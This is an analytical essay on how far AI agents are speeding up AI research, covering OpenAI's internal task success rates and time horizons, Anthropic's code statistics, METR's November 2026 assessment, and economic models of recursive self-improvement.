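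Whether a program can check the work doesn't fully explain these results. Programs can test code, yet coding for deployed models had the lowest success rate. This may be because such code has to be fast and fit into a large existing system, so passing a few tests isn't enough. Task length may also explain part of the difference, since checking a training run is usually quicker than writing software. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

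OpenAI's first report, from September, was less strict about human help. According to Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The September charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, according to The Rundown AI, which would raise the success rate if most of those tasks had failed. OpenAI changed its method before November, so combining the two reports into one trend would be a mistake.

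According to Naam, Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but for only one period. The chart therefore shows a level but not a trend. Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds that people remain involved even as parts of AI research become automated.

### Naam's comparison

Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He then uses the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to predict the task lengths at which they would succeed 80% of the time on METR's test. These are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, 33 and 41 times longer than his estimates for real tasks. He also says the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated real task lengths more than a hundredfold, although he acknowledges that its forecasters had warned of a gap.

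His second claim, that the gap is widening, matters more for whether AI will plateau. His evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. A constant gap would only push back the forecast dates, but a widening one could mean that AI performance on real work is approaching a limit that benchmarks don't show.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Suppose METR's curve also describes real work, and let 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, stand for the two ranges of task length. Fitting the curve to each month's pair of success rates gives these horizons:

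| Month in 2026 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| Growth over seven months | 2.6× | 1.3× |

The 80% figures are rough because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. Partly by luck, the October figure matches Naam's, which he had adjusted upwards to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks.

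Still, both sides can find support in the report's table. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's test. At the rate the 80% horizon grew, it would take about 19 months to double. Agents became much more likely to finish long tasks, but the length of the tasks they could finish 80% of the time grew only slightly.

### Possible reasons for the gap

OpenAI's estimates are for work its own researchers would do, while METR's times come from people who were often new to the problem. If specialists are ten times faster, Naam's gaps shrink from 33-fold and 41-fold to about 3-fold and 4-fold. Naam knows about this difference and objects that the gaps are much larger than tenfold. They are, but a tenfold correction would still remove most of each gap on a logarithmic scale. The correction may be smaller, though, because ten is the top of METR's estimated range.

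**Harder tasks.** Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents more complex work, which can hide improvement. Suppose agents improve from 60% to 70% on easy tasks and from 20% to 35% on hard ones, while the share of hard tasks rises from a quarter to a half. Overall success then rises only from 50% to 52.5%. Sorting tasks by length doesn't fix this, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. The overall rate can also exaggerate improvement if researchers learn which tasks agents are good at and delegate more of those. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed, and without a fixed set of tasks nobody can tell which effect was larger.

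The task lengths are estimates, since nobody timed a person on these tasks. If OpenAI puts a three-hour task in the 15-minute group by mistake, the agent will probably fail it, which lowers the measured success rate on short tasks. Putting a short task in a long group tends to raise the measured success rate on long tasks. Together these mistakes flatten the curve of success rate against task length, which lowers the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon.

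**Unclear instructions.** Some tasks fail however short they are, because the request is ambiguous, a tool is broken or the agent lacks permission to open a file. At an 80% standard, a few such failures have a very large effect. Take the earlier model with a 16-hour horizon and add a fixed share of tasks that always fail:

| Tasks that always fail | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 hours | 4 hours |
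| 10% | 12.8 hours | 2 hours |
| 15% | 11.2 hours | 1 hour |
| 19% | 9.9 hours | 12 minutes |

If 20% of tasks always fail, the model has no 80% horizon. Naam's adjustment is meant to deal with such failures, and he finds that the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. Unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation, because even with 19% of tasks always failing, the model would complete 69% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, and the agents completed only 46%.

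Some of these failures also arguably shouldn't be excused, because a good employee who gets a vague request asks what it means. An agent could do the same, but if it must succeed unaided, a reply from the researcher might count as help. A fair comparison would give human engineers the same requests under the same rules and count how often they failed. If people finished only 85% of the 16-minute tasks, an agent's 80% would look quite good.

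### Ceiling, lag or different tasks

Two of these explanations together can account for most of the October results. METR's 50% horizon of a working week, taken as 40 hours, becomes four hours when divided by ten to convert it into a specialist's time. If 15% of tasks also fail for reasons unrelated to length, and $\beta$ is 1, the predicted success rate is 50% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, and the predicted 80% horizon is 15 minutes. OpenAI reported success rates of 46% and 35%, and Naam estimated the 80% horizon at 16 minutes.

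So a 33-fold gap can arise without any ceiling, from the same ability measured in two ways. That doesn't prove the explanation is right, because ten is the most generous correction for human speed, 15% was chosen to fit, and Naam's estimate already allows for some unclear tasks.

The gap at the 50% standard also looks like a fairly steady lag. The real-work horizon of 51 minutes in March 2026 is about what Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved on METR's test in February 2025, 13 months earlier. October's horizon of 2.2 hours falls between those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, which reached three hours in August 2025, and puts the lag at around 15 months. When horizons grow exponentially, one that is shorter by a constant factor is also behind by a constant number of months, so these results can't distinguish a lag from a difference in human speed. In either case, performance on real work would keep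 improving as long as benchmark performance did. A forecaster who had applied METR's horizons directly to work at an AI company should keep the trend but move the dates a year or two later.

The slow growth of the 80% horizon is harder to explain. If the share of tasks that always fail had stayed at 15%, the 80% horizon should have grown as fast as the 50% horizon. Researchers may have given agents vaguer requests as they came to trust them, which would have raised that share. Or agents may have a reliability problem that extra ability on long tasks doesn't fix. That would matter a great deal for human-level AI, because people would still have to check all the work. OpenAI could find out which explanation is right by giving each new model the same few hundred past requests.

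METR's judgement tasks are a more direct way to look for a ceiling. Its staff found none of the tests that the models designed useful, and unclear instructions or mistaken time estimates can't easily explain that result. But one round of results isn't enough to tell a ceiling from a low starting point, as the first scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. If time horizons grow another tenfold over the next year and the models still can't design a useful test, it will be much harder to argue that success on checkable tasks carries over to the rest of professional work.

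## How far AI is already speeding up AI research

OpenAI's agents already do some of the work of building its next models. If this makes better models arrive sooner, and those models can do more of the work, AI progress could speed itself up, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The effect should appear first in coding. AI research is largely software, from the programs that prepare training text to those that test the finished model, and reinforcement learning improves models most at work that can be checked, as software can. But AI could transform coding and still speed up AI progress much less, because building a better model requires more than writing code.

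### From code to better models

In September 2026, OpenAI described the other work involved in AI research. Researchers think of an improvement, then write tests to judge it and software to try it at scale. They look for bugs and unsafe behaviour while the model trains, then build the ideas that worked into a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest.

A shortage of computing power can limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose 20 researchers each prepare one experiment a week, and the data centre has room for 30. If AI makes their coding eight times as fast, they can prepare 160 experiments but still run only 30, which is 1.5 times as many as before. But AI can also help researchers get more from the same computers. If bugs ruin three experiments in ten and AI catches all the bugs beforehand, researchers get 43% more usable results.

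More experiments don't always lead to better models. Researchers usually try their most promising ideas first, so the extra experiments test weaker ones. Someone also has to judge which results will hold up in larger networks and are worth using in an expensive training run.

By August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. It had risen along with the use of coding agents, but OpenAI notes that researchers also had much more compute by then, so it's unclear from the increase how much the agents contributed. A more telling sign is that fewer people attended the regular sessions several teams held to help colleagues fix failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Agents had apparently taken over much of the troubleshooting, which frees researchers' time but doesn't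 give them more compute.

### What eight times as much code means

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its shared software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It also reports that contributors merged 2.5 times as much code per day in the last quarter of 2025 as in 2021–2024, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times as much in the second.

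The 80% is poor evidence of speed. If Claude wrote all the code but engineers took as long to check it as they used to take to write it, the share would be 100% and nobody would work any faster. The eightfold increase is better evidence, but coding is only part of the job. A rule named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process. If coding takes a share $s$ of the time and becomes $k$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by

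$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If coding becomes eight times faster, an engineer who spends half of a 40-hour week coding can do the same work in 22.5 hours, with 2.5 hours of coding and 20 hours of everything else. That makes the whole job about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the other 20 hours would remain, so the job could never be more than twice as fast.

The eightfold increase in code at Anthropic is therefore puzzling. If every project needed fixed amounts of code and other work, engineers who could at most double their number of projects could at most double their code. Either much of the extra code is of little use, or engineers are using code in place of other work, for example by testing ten versions of a program instead of working out in advance which one is best.

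Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated how much faster research would go if the extra code were as useful as the old. He treated a researcher's output $Y$ as a combination of code $C$ and everything else $N$:

$$Y = C^{1/2} N^{1/2}$$

The exponents reflect his assumption that coding was half of the job. With eight times the code and no help with anything else, output would rise by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. That is the same gain as making every researcher 2.8 times faster at everything.

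Kwa also varied how easily code can replace other work, which economists measure with an elasticity of substitution. His equations give these results for an eightfold increase in code:

| How easily code replaces other work | Required gain in coding speed | Share of time then spent coding | Gain in research output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (elasticity 0.5) | 23× | 17% | 2.7× |
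| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| Easily (elasticity 2) | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend the time they save on that other work, so explaining the eightfold output requires an enormous gain in coding speed. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of the week coding, and a smaller gain is enough.

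The weak point is the assumption that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as one in 2024. AI often writes more lines to do the same thing, and people ask it for charts and small tools that they would not have bothered to write themselves. One of Kwa's colleagues at METR argued that these effects could be large. If AI uses 1.5 times as many lines, and half of the code has almost no value, useful code increases only about 2.7-fold, and research output per person rises by a factor of 1.6. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5.

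AI progress also depends on compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has suggested a rough formula for the pace of progress:

$$\text{pace} = (\text{researchers' speed})^{0.55} \times (\text{compute})^{0.45}$$

With compute unchanged, making researchers 2.8 times faster multiplies the pace by 1.8, and making them 1.6 times faster multiplies it by 1.3. Researchers would have to become 3.5 times faster to double the pace. Anthropic's estimates were consistent with these figures. In April 2026 it said that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace and had helped more with engineering than with research judgement. In its August risk report, it said research was significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

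### Trials and surveys

Counting code requires assumptions about its value. A randomised trial can avoid them by measuring how long people take to finish real tasks. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own lists for large open-source projects. Most of the tasks took an hour or two. METR randomly allowed AI on some tasks and banned it on the others. The developers estimated that AI had made them 20% more productive, but the tasks took 19% longer with it.

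Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* examines possible flaws in the trial. The developers estimated each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it, so bad estimates should have affected both groups of tasks equally. They also used the AI tools in 84% of the screen recordings from tasks where METR allowed them. Unfamiliarity with Cursor, the main coding tool in the trial, may have contributed, since only 44% had used it before, but the developers' results didn't improve as the trial went on.

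The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the trial is very weak evidence of how much AI helps now. It is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) also describes how agents' code could pass automatic tests but rarely passed manual review, a problem that a quick look at the code can miss.

When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, it found signs that developers had become faster, but the results were less reliable because many developers no longer wanted to do some of their work without AI and left those tasks out of the trial. If AI would have saved the most time on those tasks, the trial underestimated its benefit. Developers' reluctance to work without AI will probably make good trials harder to run as AI gets more useful.

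Faster coding may also produce few extra finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. By Kwa's formula, 2.8 times the code should give 1.7 times the output, but these developers had only 1.3 times the releases. If Anthropic's extra code had as little effect, eight times the code would make its researchers only about 1.7 times as productive. But releases are an imperfect measure of output, because a developer can put more improvements into each one.

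Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. The Indian Express reported that in October 2026, staff using the company's best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Under Greenblatt's formula, making researchers 12 times as fast would make AI progress 3.9 times as fast, which is more than any direct measurement supports.

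Anthropic had already seemed to endorse a smaller claim, that Claude Mythos Preview made its employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as meaning that AI helped as much as if every technical employee worked four hours for each actual hour. The article calls that very unlikely, and a fourfold gain would also have roughly doubled the pace of progress, which Anthropic said had not happened. METR (2026) found in May that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, citing the small sample and the framing of the questions, among other problems.

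OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports a sample of 101 people. A team willing to lose 40% of its members is treating six people with agents as equal to ten without them, a 1.7-fold gain. That is far below twelvefold, and extra people are worth less than faster people because they have to coordinate. The trade was hypothetical, and people may hesitate to give up colleagues, but asking what they would give up probably produces more careful answers than asking for a multiplier.

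### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI's researchers are using agents much more. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used about \$600 of agent time a day in mid-August 2026, \$1,500 in September and \$2,400 in October. A tenth of researchers used about \$23,000 or more. This is consistent with Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. In October, agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

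A software engineer paid \$120 an hour, the wage in Ord's comparison, costs \$960 for an eight-hour day. At list prices, the median researcher's agents therefore cost as much as two and a half engineers, though OpenAI pays less to run them. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. Still, spending only measures effort, so an agent that runs all night and produces nothing useful counts as much as one that finds a serious bug.

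In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so systematic errors in those ratings could affect it. By Amdahl's rule, if that 26% took no time and the rest went no faster, the whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the rest, so the total gain could be larger.

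The index rose fast, but two measurements are too few to forecast from. A straight line through them reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve passes 90% by February 2027. The economics writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027, with near full automation plausible by the end of that year. The work that people still do may also be the hardest to automate.

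Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two unpublished papers, and the papers' researchers rejected both results, which suggests that judgement may be part of that remaining work. Two papers are a very small sample, but the problem wasn't confined to one company's model. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and a further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way.

OpenAI also asked its researchers whether people or AI had come up with the main ideas in its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, the pretraining researchers said people had come up with all of them and AI had only helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For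 both models, researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

People may give themselves too much credit, especially when an idea took shape over many conversations with an agent. But the answers fit OpenAI's records from earlier in the year, in which high-level planning was a minimal part of what agents wrote. Researchers also told OpenAI that they were still better than agents at choosing promising directions and judging quality, although one had no confidence that this would last. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, making it the company's first public model with that rating, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The rating triggers stricter safeguards and doesn't measure how much faster research is going.

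Whether AI can help find a successor to the current paradigm depends more on whether it contributes ideas than on how much code it writes. The changes to GPT-6.2 Astra are an early sign that agents can contribute ideas within the current paradigm, but that is easier than replacing it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about the whole process, from code to better models, comes from a report METR published on 5 November 2026. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, algorithmic progress, headcount and spending on agents. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

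METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges more broadly that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

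METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, but that most of the current acceleration comes from AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's highly uncertain estimate of AI's share as about 80%. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the pace without that extra help would have been 1.2, so AI's contribution would be a speedup of about 1.7 times. The older period already included some help from AI, so the speedup compared with no AI at all would be somewhat larger.

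AI still speeds up AI research mostly by assisting people. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press report, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Staff described early signs that this could change soon.

METR also looked for anything that would stop progress over the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of a significant limit in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. This counts against a plateau before late 2027, and against Ord's forecast of appreciable slowing that year. But METR changed its mind about the possible limits several times as it got more detailed information, and says it isn't confident in its conclusion.

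Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, so they have to rely on METR's judgement. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said, plausibly, that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Anthropic also denied a small number of METR's requests for data.

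There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its assessments, although they give it access to their models. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. METR had also criticised Anthropic's earlier evidence. Nor did it simply accept the company's figures, concluding that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to look fast-moving. But the result was also awkward for the company, because its chief executive was calling for AI companies to slow down at the time.

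### How much of the acceleration is real

Even if METR's measurement is accurate, it mainly covers tasks that a program can check. The index may therefore be a good guide to when AI will automate coding, but it probably overstates the speedup toward human-level performance across professional work, unless skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks.

METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. Suppose the index rose 10 points a year then and 19 points a year afterwards. If temporary problems had held Anthropic below a normal pace of 13 points, the real acceleration was about 1.5 times, not 1.9. Catching up with a rival can also raise the measured acceleration, because a company that starts behind can adopt methods that others have already proved. Such gains are real for Anthropic but do less to advance the best AI available anywhere.

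**A single jump.** A lasting increase in pace is also hard to distinguish from one unusually good model. If an index that normally rises 10 points a year gets a one-time boost of 9, it rises 19 points that year and 10 the next. thezvi accepts that results from the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make this less likely. The company finished training three of them between July and October 2026, and including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

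**Rising inputs.** Faster growth in training compute has been ruled out, but other inputs may have grown, such as researchers, compute for experiments and spending on agents. Some of that growth is part of how AI speeds up research, since agents need compute to run. But a speedup that depends on fast-growing spending is harder to sustain than one that comes from better models. If the median OpenAI researcher's agent use kept doubling every month, it would pass \$9 million a day by October 2027. Use will have to grow more slowly, so further gains will depend on agents getting more done for the same money.

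OpenAI's own index shows a much smaller change. On its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI reports for the best models from all developers since late 2024, although OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily.

The comparison is limited evidence against METR's result. It sets OpenAI against the best models from every company rather than against OpenAI's own past, so it doesn't measure acceleration the way METR did. OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026 and moved researchers to safety, where documented working time rose 77% between January and September. But if AI had doubled the pace at every leading company, the best models should be improving faster than before, and Epoch AI's series shows no clear sign of that up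 to September 2026.

AI could be speeding up research substantially even if the index rises at a steady rate. If progress would have slowed from 14 points a year to 9 without AI's help, then AI would be making it about 1.6 times as fast. The same could be true at Anthropic, in which case METR's figure would be too low. To find out, researchers would have to estimate how fast each company would have progressed with the same other inputs but no AI assistance. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks of METR's report. Monthly index scores, published with headcount and the compute used for experiments, would help most because outsiders could then begin to separate AI's contribution from the effect of adding people and computers.

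## Whether AI-driven research can sustain its own acceleration

METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, but this could be a one-off gain. In a self-sustaining loop, the pace would keep rising. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts a loop as self-sustaining only if progress accelerates even when nobody adds people or computers. Full automation of AI research would not guarantee this, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

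### The growth equation

Most economic models of the loop adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work a given set of computers can do with it, and let $R$ be research effort. Then

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of $A$, and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much extra effort helps. When $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. At lower values, doubling the effort raises it by less because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. $\beta$ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. When $\beta$ is 1, doubling the quality of software halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

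When people do the research, $R$ depends mainly on hiring. Suppose a company doubles its research effort every year, and AI tools then double everyone's output once. Software improves faster at first, but the company uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the rate of improvement falls back to its old level. The company eventually settles at one year ahead of where it would have been.

If AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, $R$ rises in proportion to $A$, because better software lets the same machines do more research. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, and the outcome depends on the feedback strength

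$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

which is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. (It has nothing to do with $r'$, the chance of a successor paradigm.) Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1, grows at a steady rate if it equals 1, and slows if it is below 1.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes one year. If $\beta$ is 2, $r$ is 0.5 and each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the first five take 31 years. If $\beta$ is 0.5, $r$ is 2 and each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so the first five take 2.8 years. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would take $1/(1-0.71)$, or about 3.4, years. Software can't become infinitely good, so the equation must stop holding before then.

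### The loop with a ceiling

A simple correction is to add a ceiling $K$ on software quality:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}\left(1-\frac{A}{K}\right)$$

The new factor is close to 1 while $A$ is far below $K$, and falls to zero as $A$ approaches it. The table puts the ceiling at 100 times today's quality and again lets the first doubling take one year without a ceiling:

| Feedback strength ($r$) | Time to half the ceiling | Time to 90% | Time to 99% | Final level |
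|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68 years | 229 years | 460 years | 100 |
| 1 | 6.6 years | 9.8 years | 13.3 years | 100 |
| 2 | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 4.1 years | 100 |

Feedback strength determines how fast software reaches the ceiling but doesn't change the ceiling itself. With $r$ at 2, raising the ceiling to 1,000 would add only about two months to the time needed to get halfway there.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) expect strong feedback, but their model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* accounts for how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They guess that full automation of AI research has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, but only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

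$K$ limits how efficient software can be, but the dispute about a plateau is mainly about what AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues note that efficiency could keep accelerating even if AI's abilities reached a hard limit.

A model in which research consists of many tasks shows what this would do to the loop. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, assumes that AI can do some of the tasks and people have to do the rest. If people must always do a share $h$ of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most

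$$h^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 6 if people must do half the tasks and about 370 if they must do a tenth. If extra work on one task can't make up for another at all, $\sigma$ is zero and the limits are 2 and 10, as in Amdahl's rule. Once research output nears its limit, better software no longer adds much to it, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. A ceiling that keeps AI from doing some necessary research tasks therefore turns the loop into a one-off speedup, though it could be a very large one.

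Progress can come in what Cunningham and colleagues call "growth spurts" when some parts of the research process have less room to improve than others. If two steps each use half of a process's compute and AI can improve only one of them, the process can become at most twice as efficient. Similarly, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve at most twofold. Progress could accelerate sharply while AI made these gains, then slow down when only the difficult parts remained.

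### Estimates of the loop's strength

AI has not yet done enough research on its own for anyone to measure $r$ directly for AI researchers, so most estimates come from human-led research. If software quality and research effort both grow at steady rates, $r$ is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, based mainly on how quickly the compute needed to run models at a fixed standard has fallen. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which makes $r$ about 1.07.

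Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that feedback could be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of research. Tadepalli compares his result with theirs and with others, including Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's *Estimating idea production* (2024) and Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025):

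| Estimate | Central value of $r$ | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | None given | 1–4 | How fast software improved in several fields as research inputs grew |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
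| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mainly the compute needed to run language models |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. The estimates also share evidence, since Davidson and Houlden say both Forethought papers draw heavily on Besiroglu and colleagues' work.

The main uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency makes $r$ 1.3, and a tenfold gain makes it 2.7. But Gundlach and colleagues attributed most past gains to changes that help more as compute grows, and the loop is supposed to work on a fixed set of computers. In their reconstruction, the gains that did not depend on scale came to only about 2.6-fold over 11 years, which would put $r$ at about 0.1. That figure is probably too low, because it comes from experiments on small networks and leaves out better training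 data. Estimates made while compute was growing quickly are probably too high.

Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. He estimates the speed from METR's time horizons. If AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. By this measure, AI is taking over tasks more than three times as fast as the loop requires. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs.

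He warns that this is not a 49% probability that the loop will sustain itself. His model leaves out compute for experiments, which could make the result too high, and AI with better research judgement than any person, which could make it too low. It also assumes that AI keeps automating the same fraction of the remaining work each time its horizon doubles, which rules out a ceiling on research ability. METR's judgement tasks give some reason to doubt that assumption, since models with very long horizons still could not design a useful test of AI.

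Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how much each gain in AI ability adds to research. Their condition for a self-sustaining loop is that three numbers multiply to more than 1. The first is the return to research effort, which they put at 1 because efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. The second is how much research effort rises with AI ability, and the third, about 6.5, is how much ability rises with efficiency. The second number therefore has to be more than $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to raise research output by more than about 15%.

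They estimate the actual increase at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity over roughly that range, starting when AI seemed to help little. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true increase is probably smaller.

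However, the average may hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that the gain per point is growing. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough but could soon become so.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and estimates that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. He credits the model to Cunningham and colleagues, so the two results are not independent. In their model, a shortfall that large would mean the 16 points had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, which is close to the lower estimates of AI's effect on researchers and much less than Anthropic's staff reported.

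### What METR's finding changes

Both calculations came before METR's November report on Anthropic, which makes the loop harder to dismiss as negligible. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also found AI's contribution growing over time, a pattern that a self-feeding loop would also produce.

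But fast-growing inputs could do the same. In the growth equation, the pace can double at any value of $r$ if research effort grows twice as fast. With $r$ at 0.5, effort must double twice a year for software to double once a year, and four times a year for software to double twice. Companies have recently increased their use of AI at rates like these. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't grow 100-fold again once it has passed 1%, so this source of growth is temporary.

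Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A simple calculation shows how that could happen. In the past 12 months, Anthropic made about two years of progress at its old rate. If each further two years' worth takes half as long as the last, the next takes six months, the one after that takes three, and infinitely many fit into a year. If the pace instead stays doubled, the coming year brings two more years' worth. After six months, compounding would have produced two years' worth of progress and a steady pace one, so outsiders may soon be able to rule out the fastest version.

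A weaker loop would be much harder to detect. With $\lambda$ at 1 and $r$ at 1.1, each doubling takes 94% as long as the last, a change that noisy benchmark scores could easily hide. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also argues, using a more general model, that rapid progress can occur without a self-amplifying loop and that such a loop can start before anyone sees an acceleration.

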